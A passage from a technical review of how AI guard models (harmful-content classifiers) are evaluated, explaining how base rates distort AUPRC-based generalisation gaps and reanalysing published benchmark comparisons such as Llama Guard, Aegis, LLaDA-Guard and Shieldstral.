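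| Top two | 80% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Top three | 100% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Average precision | | | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The last row is the average of the three precisions, weighted by the recall that each threshold adds (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). The base rates are realistic. The OpenAI Moderation set has a base rate of 31%, the full ToxicChat has 7%, and the WildGuardMix test prompts have close to 48%. If the 48% dataset is the ID test set and the other two are OOD, the OOD mean is 0.72 and the gap is 0.19. Recall and FPR are the same on all three datasets, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, not from worse ranking.

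*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) shows that base rates can also change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a rival classifier catches 70% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR and the rest only at an 80% FPR. At a base rate of 48%, its AP is 0.85, below the first classifier's 0.91, but at 7% it is ahead, with 0.61 against 0.59. Its gap over the same three datasets is 0.15, so it would appear to generalise better than the first classifier, although neither does any worse on the OOD data. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could pick the base rate at which their own method wins, and they recommend plotting AUPRC against the base rate instead of giving one number.

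### Corrections for the base rate

A simple precaution is to print a random classifier's score beside each result, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did throughout their tables. One can also rescale AP to (AP − π) / (1 − π), which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking at any base rate. The invented classifier then scores 0.83, 0.78 and 0.56, and the gap shrinks only from 0.19 to 0.16.

The rescaling fixes the two ends of the scale but not what happens between them. Applied to the precision at a single threshold, it gives

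(precision − π) / (1 − π) = π (TPR − FPR) / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

The rescaled precision is 0 when TPR equals FPR and 1 when FPR is zero, but otherwise it still depends on the base rate π. For example, when the invented classifier flags its top two levels, the rescaled precision is 0.88 at a base rate of 48% and 0.51 at 7%.

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, measured from the worst possible ranking instead of a random one. Even if every harmless item ranks above every harmful one, precision climbs to π by the end of the list, so the area under the curve cannot be zero. They proved that the smallest possible area is

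AUPRC_min = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π,

which is 0.29 at a base rate of 48%, 0.17 at 31% and 0.04 at 7%. They recommend rescaling AUPRC so that this minimum becomes 0. For the invented classifier, this leaves a gap of 0.18.

Their own experiment also shows that this correction can leave most of the gap in place. They tested one model, which predicted who advises whom in a university department, on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives and on data with 24 negatives for each positive. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on the balanced data and 0.330 on the imbalanced data, a gap of 0.521. After rescaling, the scores were 0.785 and 0.316, a gap of 0.469.

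Reweighting works better. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference base rate π₀ and compute precision as if every dataset had it:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w FP), with w = π (1 − π₀) / (π₀ (1 − π)),

where TP and FP are the numbers of harmful and harmless items flagged. Suppose the 7% dataset has 10,000 prompts. Flagging the top two levels catches 560 of its 700 harmful prompts and produces 465 false positives. With a reference of 31%, w is 0.17, so the 465 false positives count as 78 and precision becomes 0.88, exactly as on the 31% dataset. Doing this at every threshold gives an AP of 0.85 on all three datasets and a gap of zero.

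Siblini and colleagues calibrated AUPRC because they could not tell from AUPRC alone whether a fraud detection model had become worse at its job. Both AUPRC and the share of fraudulent transactions had fallen over time. In simulations where only the base rate changed, from 50% down to 0.1%, ordinary AUPRC fell sharply while the calibrated version barely changed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same correction to F1.

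The reference base rate determines how much false positives affect calibrated AUPRC. On four datasets with less than 1% positives, calibrated AUPRC with a reference of 50% ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC. Siblini and colleagues therefore advise staying close to the data's own base rate unless there is a reason to depart from it. Preparing to deploy a guard model is one such reason, because live traffic usually contains a much smaller share of harmful content than test sets do.

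But a very low reference makes the result noisy. With a reference of 0.1%, each false positive in the OpenAI Moderation set would count as about 450. An FPR of 1% there amounts to only 12 prompts, so a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. Brabec and colleagues point out that a test set needs enough negatives to measure a low FPR. They also advise against discarding harmless items to reach a desired base rate, a common alternative to reweighting. When they tried both methods on a detector for images of agamas, a kind of lizard, the curves from discarding varied considerably with the random selection of negatives.

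Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, change both axes of the graph. They replace precision with precision gain, (precision − π) / ((1 − π) precision), and recall with recall gain, which has the same form. Williams found that precision gain simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, which does not involve the base rate at all. Recall gain, however, is

1 + [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − 1/TPR),

which does. At low base rates, recall gain is close to 1 for almost any recall, so the few thresholds with the highest precision cover most of the graph. The area under the invented classifier's curve is therefore 0.92 at a base rate of 48%, 0.95 at 31% and 0.97 at 7%. The gap is now negative, as if the classifier did better on unfamiliar data.

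AUROC needs no correction, because it is computed from recall and FPR alone. The invented classifier has an AUROC of 0.94 on every dataset. These are all the results side by side, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Measure | 48% harmful (ID) | 31% harmful (OOD) | 7% harmful (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| AP rescaled from random scoring | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
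| AP rescaled from the worst ranking | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| AP reweighted to 31% harmful | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

Only reweighting and AUROC remove the false gap. Reweighting requires the scores of individual items, or at least recall and FPR at many thresholds, so readers who have only a published AUPRC can't do it. Developers can publish AUROC beside AUPRC with almost no extra work. If AUPRC falls on outside data and AUROC doesn't, the base rate is the first explanation to consider, although errors near the top of a ranking can also lower AUPRC a lot while hardly affecting AUROC.

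IBM's 8B guard model shows this pattern in *Granite Guardian* (2024), though the metric there is F1, which also depends on the base rate. Its F1 was 0.874 on prompts from the first Aegis dataset (65% harmful), 0.745 on the OpenAI Moderation set (31%) and 0.649 on the human-labelled part of ToxicChat (13%). Its AUROC on the same three sets was 0.924, 0.918 and 0.940. ToxicChat was therefore the hardest of the three for this model by F1 but the easiest by AUROC. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may also explain some of the difference in F1.

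Neither method can correct for harmless items of a different kind. ToxicChat's test split contains 362 harmful prompts. *Granite Guardian* uses them with 2,491 harmless prompts, while *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), which builds a detector from a chatbot's own first-token probabilities, uses them with 4,721. Perspective API had already classified the extra 2,230 as harmless, so they may be easier than the others. If they were like the others, the invented classifier's AP would fall from 0.70 to 0.59, but if a classifier ranks them all below every harmful prompt, its AUPRC doesn't change. Reweighting the larger version to a 13% base rate would then give too high a score, because reweighting treats all the harmless prompts as equally representative.

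### Averaging across datasets

The usual average gives each dataset the same weight, so good scores on most datasets can hide a very poor score on one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models on six outside datasets. Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B have nearly the same average AUPRC, at 0.877 and 0.873. ShieldGemma's scores lie between 0.80 and 0.91, while Llama Guard 3 gets at least 0.87 on five datasets but only 0.58 on ToxicChat. A company with a chatbot like the one behind ToxicChat would therefore have good reason to prefer ShieldGemma.

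The base rate can't explain the difference between the two models on ToxicChat, since both were tested on the same prompts. It may explain part of the difference between Llama Guard 3's result on ToxicChat and its other results. On BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses of which 57% are harmful, Llama Guard 3's AUPRC was 0.89. Yet in *Granite Guardian*'s tests, Llama Guard 3's AUROC was higher on ToxicChat (0.865) than on BeaverTails (0.831).

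Boyd and colleagues give an example from a film database, where the base rate was near 50% for predicting a person's gender and near 5% for predicting genre. An AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than guessing on gender and fairly good on genre, but a mean weights both scores equally.

Flach and Kull object to averaging precision at all. If precision is 0.5 on one dataset and 0.1 on another, the arithmetic mean is 0.3. But reviewers see one false alarm per harmful item found on the first dataset and nine on the second. The average is five, which corresponds to a precision of 0.17. This is a good reason not to read average AUPRC as a measure of workload. The average still has a meaning, because AP is the average precision at the rank of a randomly chosen harmful item, but operators rarely care about that quantity.

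An alternative is to pool all the items into one test set and compute a single AUPRC. Pooling gives larger datasets more weight and compares scores across datasets. The classifier described earlier scored harmless prompts at 0.1 and harmful ones at 0.3 on familiar data, and harmless prompts at 0.5 and harmful ones at 0.9 on unfamiliar data. Its AUPRC is 1 on each dataset. If the two datasets are equally large and half harmful, the pooled AUPRC is 0.83, because unfamiliar harmless prompts score higher than familiar harmful ones. A pooled AUPRC therefore reflects shifts in the scores that a mean of separate AUPRCs does not, which is useful to an operator who must use one threshold for everything.

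Pooling can also raise a classifier's AUPRC if it only recognises which dataset an item came from. Suppose two datasets are the same size, with 90% of items harmful in the first and 10% in the second. A classifier that gives every item in the first dataset the same high score and every item in the second the same low score can't tell harmful from harmless within either. Its mean AUPRC is 0.50, the same as random scoring, but its pooled AUPRC is 0.86.

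*Granite Guardian* reports both pooled results and AUROC for each of eight tests, and two models rank differently depending on which is used. Llama Guard 3 8B scores higher than the 1B version on the pooled data, with an AUROC of 0.826 against 0.796 and an AUPRC of 0.819 against 0.775. But the 1B model has the higher mean across the eight separate AUROCs, at 0.857 against 0.833. The reversal comes from one test with only 449 of the more than 11,000 items, on which the 8B model scores 0.558 and the 1B model 0.866. Without that test, the 8B model would also have the higher mean, at 0.872 against 0.856.

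That test may not measure how well a model detects harm. It consists of responses to XSTest prompts, with refusals labelled benign and compliant answers labelled harmful. More than half of the XSTest prompts are safe, so many helpful answers to innocent questions are apparently labelled harmful. A guard model that correctly judged these answers to be benign would score lower.

*RealGuard* (2026) averages in a third way, weighting each dataset's F1 by its number of items. Llama Guard 3 8B scores 68.8% on prompts this way, compared with 80.0% for the plain mean of the same six scores. Most of the difference comes from two small datasets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. They contain only harmful prompts, and the model scores about 99% on both.

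### Datasets with only one class

Every classifier gets an AUPRC of 1 on an all-harmful dataset such as HarmBench, so including one in an average raises the average without measuring anything about the classifier. If we add HarmBench as a third OOD dataset for the invented classifier, its OOD mean rises from 0.72 to 0.81 and the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.10. Adding HarmBench also reduces the differences between models' averages, because every model gets the same score on it.

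AUPRC is undefined on a dataset without harmful items, since there is nothing to recall. Several researchers use another measure for datasets that are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. *AEGIS* (2024), the paper on NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset, reports AUPRC on mixed datasets but accuracy on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, all harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* likewise gives only accuracy for PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and leaves it out of the average. Accuracy equals recall on an all-harmful set and one minus the FPR on an all-harmless set. These figures are informative only when readers see them together, since a model can get a perfect score on either by always giving the same answer.

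Other researchers add harmless items to an all-harmful benchmark so that they can compute AUPRC, and the result depends largely on which items they add and how many. With HarmBench's 239 harmful prompts and 239 harmless ones, the hypothetical classifier has an AP of 0.92. The AP falls to 0.64 with ten harmless prompts for each harmful one, and to 0.21 with a hundred.

The kind of harmless item can matter just as much. If the added items are ordinary requests for recipes or homework help, a decent classifier will rank nearly all of them below the harmful prompts, and AUPRC will be close to 1 however many there are. PHTest prompts would be much harder to rank correctly. In *Safety Reconstructed*, WildGuard flagged 23% of them, the 2B version of Granite Guardian 72% and Llama Guard 3 8B only 5%. Combining HarmBench with PHTest would therefore give Llama Guard 3 an advantage it would not have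 if the harmless items were homework questions.

### Uncertainty about items and datasets

An average AUPRC is uncertain because each dataset contains a limited number of items and because the researchers could have chosen other datasets. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the score, can estimate the uncertainty from both sources.

One resamples the harmful and harmless items separately within each dataset to keep the base rate fixed. Related items should stay together. For example, some versions of SafeRLHF contain a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt, so one should resample prompts rather than individual responses. To compare two models, one scores both on the same resampled items and takes the difference. For the gap, one also resamples the ID test set, because its score is an estimate too.

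This procedure estimates how much the average would vary with new items from the same sources. It doesn't account for variation from new sources, which is usually what people have in mind when they ask whether a classifier generalises. To include that variation, one first resamples the datasets with replacement, then resamples the items within them.

Uncertainty from the choice of datasets can be very different from uncertainty from the choice of items within them. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has an average AUPRC of 0.941 and WildGuard 0.927. Qwen3Guard leads by 0.060 on ToxicChat and by 0.010 or less on three other datasets, and is very slightly behind on the other two. ToxicChat supplies three quarters of the total lead. About a third of resamples of the six datasets would not include ToxicChat, and without it the average lead shrinks from 0.013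 to 0.004. Adding more items to each dataset would not remove this dependence on ToxicChat. Six datasets are also too few for bootstrapping to give a reliable interval, so it is better to report each dataset's score and the average with each dataset left out in turn.

### What a gap can consist of

There is a way to check for each of the five possible causes of a gap:

| Component | What is different | A way to check |
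|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss | The classifier puts more harmless items above harmful ones because the content is unfamiliar | See what remains after the other four checks |
| Base rate | The outside data have a smaller share of harmful items | Reweight to a common base rate, or compare AUROC |
| Label definition | The outside dataset follows another policy | Relabel a sample under the training policy |
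| Difficulty | Harmful items are subtler, or harmless ones look more dangerous | Train a second classifier on the outside dataset and test it on a held-out part |
| Leakage | The classifier has already trained on some of the ID test items | Search the training data for test items, or write new ones |

Leakage can also hide a gap. If the training data includes a public benchmark, the "OOD" score is too high and the measured gap too small. *Granite Guardian*, for instance, did not account for any overlap between the baseline models' training data and its benchmarks.

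The components of the gap often occur together. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nemotron-Safety-8B correctly classified 64.8% of published prompts but only 24.1% of newly written ones. The published prompts may have been in its training data, but the intent of the new ones was also better disguised, so difficulty could account for some or all of the drop.

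The gap can be split into a ranking loss and a base-rate effect in more than one way. Suppose the invented classifier ranks prompts less well on the 7% dataset, where it catches 40% of harmful prompts at a 1% FPR, 70% at 5% and all of them only at 60%. Its AP there is 0.49, which is 0.42 below its ID score. With its original recall and FPR, its AP at a 7% base rate would have been 0.59, so the weaker ranking lowers AP by 0.10 and the base rate accounts for the other 0.32. At the ID base rate of 48%, the same weaker ranking would lower AP by only 0.06, which leaves 0.36 for the base rate.

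## Published comparisons of guard models on their own and other test sets

Developers usually publish a guard model with a table comparing it with older classifiers on their own held-out data and a few public datasets. These tables are the main published evidence on how guard models generalise. Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. Inan and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and generated responses with one of Meta's internal Llama models. Meta's red team labelled the prompts and responses under a policy with six categories of harm. Inan and colleagues then trained Llama Guard on a random three quarters of the examples and tested it on the rest.

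These are the AUPRC values for prompts, with the share of harmful prompts in each dataset:

| | Llama Guard's own test set | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmful | about 48% | 31% | 7% (13% in the human-labelled test part) |
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's generalisation gap in average AUPRC is 0.945 minus the mean of 0.847 and 0.626, or 0.21.

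### Base rates and Llama Guard's drop

Llama Guard's AUPRC is higher on test sets with higher base rates. It drops by 0.32 between Llama Guard's own test set and ToxicChat. The invented classifier's AUPRC dropped by the same amount when the base rate fell from 48% to 7% and its recall and FPR stayed fixed. A change in base rate alone could therefore produce a drop of this size, but this doesn't show that it caused Llama Guard's drop, because the match depends on the recall and FPR we chose for the invented classifier. With a base rate of 13% instead of 7%, that classifier's AUPRC would have dropped by only 0.21.

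Results in *RigorLLM* suggest that the base rate matters a lot on ToxicChat. *RigorLLM* tested the same three classifiers on the first 1,000 prompts of ToxicChat's test part, of which 223 (22%) were toxic. Llama Guard scored 0.798, OpenAI's service 0.716 and Perspective 0.636. These scores are 0.10 to 0.17 higher than those of Inan and colleagues, and the higher base rate is the most obvious reason for all three increases. Differences in how the two teams ran the classifiers seem to matter less, because on the OpenAI Moderation set, where both used nearly the same prompts, the scores in *RigorLLM* are 0.02 to 0.03 lower. The first 1,000 ToxicChat prompts could also be easier than the others.

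### Comparing classifiers within each dataset

A better test uses the same table but compares the classifiers with each other on one dataset at a time. Within a column, all three face the same prompts, the same labels and the same base rate. This is how far Llama Guard is ahead in each:

| Llama Guard's lead over | Own test set | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.217 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
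| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.181 | −0.009 | 0.038 |

Llama Guard's lead is much larger on its own test set than elsewhere. OpenAI's service leads only on the dataset that OpenAI labelled under its own policy. ToxicChat is the closest to a neutral test, since none of the three classifiers trained on it, and Llama Guard leads there by a modest amount. Llama Guard is probably a somewhat better classifier in general, but most of its lead on its own test set does not carry over to other datasets.

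Much of Llama Guard's advantage on its own test set probably comes from how harm is defined. About 69% of the harmful prompts in its data concern criminal planning, illegal weapons or controlled substances, and neither rival classifier has a category for any of these. Each rival's overall score is its highest category score, so OpenAI's service would get full credit for flagging a question about drugs as "violence". But a classifier whose policy treats drugs as harmless would not be expected to give such a question a high score in any category.

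Inan and colleagues' results by category fit this explanation. To score a competing classifier on one category, they compared the harmful prompts in that category with the safe prompts and left out all other harmful prompts. Under this method, random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.20 for violence and hate, 0.07 for controlled substances and 0.02 for weapons. OpenAI's service scored 0.666, 0.085 and 0.035, so it separated hateful and violent prompts from safe ones fairly well but was close to chance on drugs and weapons. Llama Guard scored 0.857, 0.944 and 0.798 on the same categories, although its task was harder because harmful prompts from other categories counted as negatives.

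Leads in AUPRC are not fully comparable between datasets, because they also depend on the base rate. On the ToxicChat prompts in *RigorLLM*, 22% of which are toxic, Llama Guard leads Perspective by 0.162 and OpenAI's service by 0.082, compared with 0.094 and 0.038 in the original table. Part of Llama Guard's extra lead on its own test set could therefore come from that set's high base rate.

Comparing how far each classifier falls short of a perfect score partly removes the effect of the base rate, π. In the formula from McDermott and colleagues, the shortfall is (1 − π) times an average over false positives, so 1 − π cancels when we divide one classifier's shortfall by another's on the same test set. The base rate still has some effect through the share of items flagged. Perspective's shortfall is 4.9 times Llama Guard's on Llama Guard's own test set, 1.4 times on OpenAI Moderation and 1.3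 times on ToxicChat. Llama Guard's advantage on its own test set therefore looks even larger by this measure.

The gap between Llama Guard and OpenAI's service on Llama Guard's own prompts is larger in F1 than in AUPRC. At a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.872 and OpenAI's service has 0.389, a difference of 0.48, compared with 0.18 in AUPRC. OpenAI's service had a precision of 87% at that threshold but a recall of only 25%, so some of the difference in F1 comes from a threshold that was too high for it.

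### Giving Llama Guard the new policy

Since Llama Guard reads its policy as part of the input, Inan and colleagues could test how much of the drop on the OpenAI Moderation set came from applying the wrong definition of harm. They changed the instruction and kept the model and the test prompts the same:

| Instruction | AUPRC on OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard's own policy | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories with short descriptions | 0.847 |
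| The same, with two to four examples per category | 0.872 |

With the examples, Llama Guard overtook OpenAI's service, which scored 0.856. The total gain of 0.035 is about a third of the distance between 0.837 and Llama Guard's score on its own test set. The base rate is the same in all three rows, so the gain reflects better ranking under OpenAI's labels. Most of it came from the examples, while the category descriptions added only 0.010. The examples probably helped clarify which prompts OpenAI counts as harmful, especially since some were safe prompts that look harmful. If they resembled the test prompts, they may also have made the content more familiar.

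Inan and colleagues then trained Llama Guard further on parts of ToxicChat. With 20% of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as Llama 2, the model it was built from, with all of it. Earlier training under a different policy had therefore made the new policy easier to learn. However, the graph of these results exaggerates Llama Guard's initial advantage, because Llama 2 gave malformed answers without training on ToxicChat and the researchers recorded its AUPRC as zero. A random classifier's score, 0.07 to 0.13, would have been a fairer starting point.

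### Aegis, and a service that scores higher away from home

NVIDIA followed the same pattern in *AEGIS*. Its researchers trained Llama Guard further on 11,000 conversations from the first Aegis dataset and made two versions. The "defensive" version learned to treat items marked "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the "permissive" version learned to treat them as safe. Their results in AUPRC were:

| | Aegis test set | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
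|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.930 | 0.845 | 0.664 |
| Defensive version | 0.941 | 0.844 | 0.699 |
| Permissive version | 0.941 | 0.847 | 0.703 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.895 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.860 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The researchers copied Inan and colleagues' scores for OpenAI's service and Perspective on the two public datasets. They ran Llama Guard again and got 0.664 on ToxicChat, higher than the 0.626 that Inan and colleagues reported, even though they used Llama Guard's default policy instead of ToxicChat's. The difference of 0.038 equals Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's service on ToxicChat in the original table.

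Llama Guard's 0.930 on the Aegis test set is close to an in-distribution result. The prompts in Aegis and in Llama Guard's training data both came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so Llama Guard had trained on very similar prompts and perhaps on some of the same ones. This left little room for improvement. The extra training added 0.011 on the Aegis test set, at most 0.002 on OpenAI Moderation and up to 0.039 on ToxicChat. Models don't usually gain more on outside data than on their own test set, but the shortfall from a perfect score shrank by similar proportions on Aegis (16%) and ToxicChat (12%).

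*AEGIS* concludes that the older classifiers have trouble with data outside their training distribution. The AUPRC values don't support this very well. OpenAI's service scored 0.895 on the Aegis test set, higher than its 0.856 on OpenAI's own data. The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 marked "Needs Caution", so its base rate is 53% or 66%, depending on whether the last group counts as unsafe. OpenAI's set has a base rate of 31%. By the usual formula, OpenAI's service would have a negative generalisation gap between these two datasets, which is more likely to come from the difference in base rates than from a better ability to classify unfamiliar data.

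The problem is much clearer in the F1 scores on the Aegis test set, which were only 0.34 for OpenAI's service and 0.24 for Perspective. Both services ranked the items far better than chance but flagged too few of them.

### LLaDA-Guard: which label better explains the text

By 2026, tables of this kind covered many more models. One of the largest to use AUPRC is in *Safety Reconstructed*, which introduces LLaDA-Guard. Most guard models read a text and estimate how likely the word "unsafe" is to come next. LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how likely the text is given each label, "safe" and "unsafe".

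It can do this because it builds on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model. Such a model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, where an ordinary language model learns to predict the next word. To judge a prompt, the system hides 15% of its tokens and asks the model for the probability of the hidden tokens, first with the label "unsafe" in view and then with "safe". It averages over three random choices of hidden tokens and scales the result up to the length of the whole prompt. The score is

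s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

If the first term is −40 and the second is −43, the score is 3. If both labels were equally likely to begin with, the probability of harm is then 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 95%. To judge a response, the system hides only tokens in the response.

The score estimates the log of the likelihood ratio, which would give the best possible ranking if the probabilities were exact. They are approximate, so good results are not guaranteed. The practical argument for the method is that a model trained to produce only one word can rely on a few telling phrases, while LLaDA-Guard has to account for the whole text. Its training set has 40,000 examples, 71% from Aegis 2.0 and the rest from WildGuardMix. Training rewards both a high probability for the text under its correct label and a large margin over its probability under the other label.

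They then compared it with 12 other guard models on six outside datasets. These are the results for some of them:

| | Average AUPRC | Average F1 | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.898 | 0.689 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.838 | 0.706 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.776 |
| NVIDIA's NemoGuard 8B | 0.906 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.768 |
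| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.560 | 0.512 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.718 | 0.357 | 0.637 | 0.302 |

Qwen3Guard has the highest average AUPRC and LLaDA-Guard the highest average F1. On four of the six datasets, the model with the best AUPRC differs from the one with the best F1. The clearest case is ToxicChat, where Qwen3Guard has the best AUPRC but trails LLaDA-Guard by almost nine points of F1. Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, and the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe, which probably makes it flag too much on a dataset with few toxic prompts. For prompts like these, an operator who can choose a threshold on their own data would have reason to prefer Qwen3Guard. Otherwise, LLaDA-Guard would be the better choice.

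Newer and larger guard models do not always have a higher average AUPRC. Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3, and ShieldGemma 27B scores much lower than ShieldGemma 9B (0.877).

LLaDA-Guard seems to have almost no generalisation gap on average, but the gap varies between datasets. In a test of different masking rates, its AUPRC was about 0.93 on validation data from Aegis 2.0 and averaged 0.927 on the six outside datasets. Those six scores ranged from 0.845 on ToxicChat, about 0.08 below the Aegis 2.0 score, to 0.981 on responses to XSTest prompts, which is above it. Aegis 2.0 may also be hard to score well on. Annotators of the first Aegis dataset agreed only about 74% of the time, and if agreement on the second is similar, no classifier could match its labels perfectly.

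Two of the six outside datasets, XSTest prompts and XSTest responses, are only loosely outside the training distribution of WildGuard and LLaDA-Guard, because both models trained on data from WildGuardMix, which includes imitations of XSTest prompts.

To test the new scoring method, the researchers also had the trained LLaDA-Guard predict the word "safe" or "unsafe" directly. Its mean AUPRC on five of the datasets was 0.889 with direct prediction and 0.916 with the new method, which did better on every dataset. However, the model was trained for the new method and not for direct answers, which weakens this evidence. A fairer comparison would train a second copy of LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples to give direct answers.

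In another test, they attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, in 250 pairs, and asked each guard model to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses, showed almost no change. A guard model that partly judges the prompt can still do well on datasets where harmful prompts usually get harmful responses, but would do worse on responses from a chatbot that refuses most harmful prompts.

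### Shieldstral and policies it has not trained on

Guard models do worse on outside data partly because datasets follow different policies, and some newer models take the policy as input with each query. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents a 3B model that answers a yes/no question about a text or image, such as "Does this content promote violence?". The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Because every dataset's categories can be turned into questions, the developers could combine many public datasets with conflicting policies into about 54.1 million training samples.

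Texts were often paired with several questions. A message that encourages someone to set fire to an occupied house, for example, gets a "yes" for physical violence and a "no" for a related category that it doesn't violate, so the model can't do well just by recognising harm in general. About 4.4 million samples came from language models that rewrote safe texts to violate one category while avoiding a similar one.

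Shieldstral had an average F1 of 84.9% on standard text benchmarks, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before it answers. Shieldstral was not trained on the test items, but most of its training data came from public safety datasets. The benchmarks probably include test splits from some of those same datasets, so the average is likely to mix in-distribution and out-of-distribution results.

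A separate test comes closer to measuring generalisation across policies. The developers designed 52 new narrow categories, with different names and boundaries from those used in training, and generated test items with different language models. The negative items are also harmful but belong to a neighbouring category, so a guard model that flags everything harmful would get them wrong. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 94.1%.

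On a validation set for the same categories, *Shieldstral* also gives results for each stage of training:

| Training data | F1 on new policies | F1 on Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 61.1% | 88.5% |
| Public and generated data | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Weighted merge of both models and a general chat model | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The generated data made the model slightly worse on a familiar benchmark and much better on new policies, at least by F1. The developers also take the 61.1% as evidence that public data alone lets the model generalise to unseen policies, but a model that always answered "yes" would score higher. Before any safety training, the model answered "no" every time and was right on 37.8% of the items, so the correct answer to the other 62.2% is "yes", and always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 77%.

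The model trained only on public data still did better than guessing, because 91% of the items it flagged were real violations. But its recall was 46%, which may have been because it ranked items poorly or because the threshold of 0.5 was too high for the new questions. AUPRC would help distinguish these explanations, and Shieldstral produces the continuous score needed to compute it, but the published comparison uses F1.

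### Fourteen models and one source of safe text

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 models, with recall as the main measure. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, at 84%, while Llama Guard 4 caught only 33% of the harmful items and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 25%. The benchmark combines four public datasets, but all 35,938 safe items come from one of them, RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text from the web. Its items count as safe if Perspective API gave them a toxicity score of 0.5 or less. A model's false positives are therefore items on which it disagreed with Perspective API, and some may be harmful items that Perspective API missed.

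The comparison reports AUROC but not AUPRC. Its AUROC values match the average of recall and one minus the FPR, which is what AUROC equals when a model gives only yes/no verdicts. For Qwen3Guard, a recall of 84% and an FPR of 46% give 0.69. These values therefore don't measure how well the models would rank items at other thresholds. Some of the published figures also conflict. The main table gives Llama Guard 4 a precision of 79%, while the counts in its error chart imply 60%.

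Harsh and colleagues also changed the definition of harm while keeping the texts and the models' verdicts fixed. They raised the Perspective score above which an item counts as harmful from 0.3 to 0.7, which reduced the share of harmful items from 90.6% to 24.4%. Qwen3Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, while its recall rose from 71% to 92%. They describe the ranking of models as stable, which is roughly true for the best models by recall. By F1, however, the change in labels alone moves Qwen3Guard from first of the 14 models to tenth.

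EthicalEye and Llama Guard 4 each did better on the kind of content their developers built them for. EthicalEye, a small model for detecting toxic language, caught 71% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts but only 7% of those from HarmBench. Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts and 92% of those from HarmBench. Base rates can't explain these differences, because recall doesn't depend on them. Overall recall depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of content, which favours EthicalEye because RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful items and HarmBench 0.2%.

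### Training data, policies and sampling error

Some of the models in the *Safety Reconstructed* table have undisclosed training data, so we can't be sure that all six outside datasets are OOD for them. ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set have been available for years, and newer models may have trained on them or on closely related data. Qwen3Guard's 0.6B version scores 0.878 on ToxicChat, higher than every model from another developer in the table, including some more than ten times its size, but it has no such advantage on the OpenAI Moderation set. We would expect this pattern if Alibaba had trained it on ToxicChat or very similar prompts, though good training data from another source could have the same effect. Tests with newly written prompts can help settle this.

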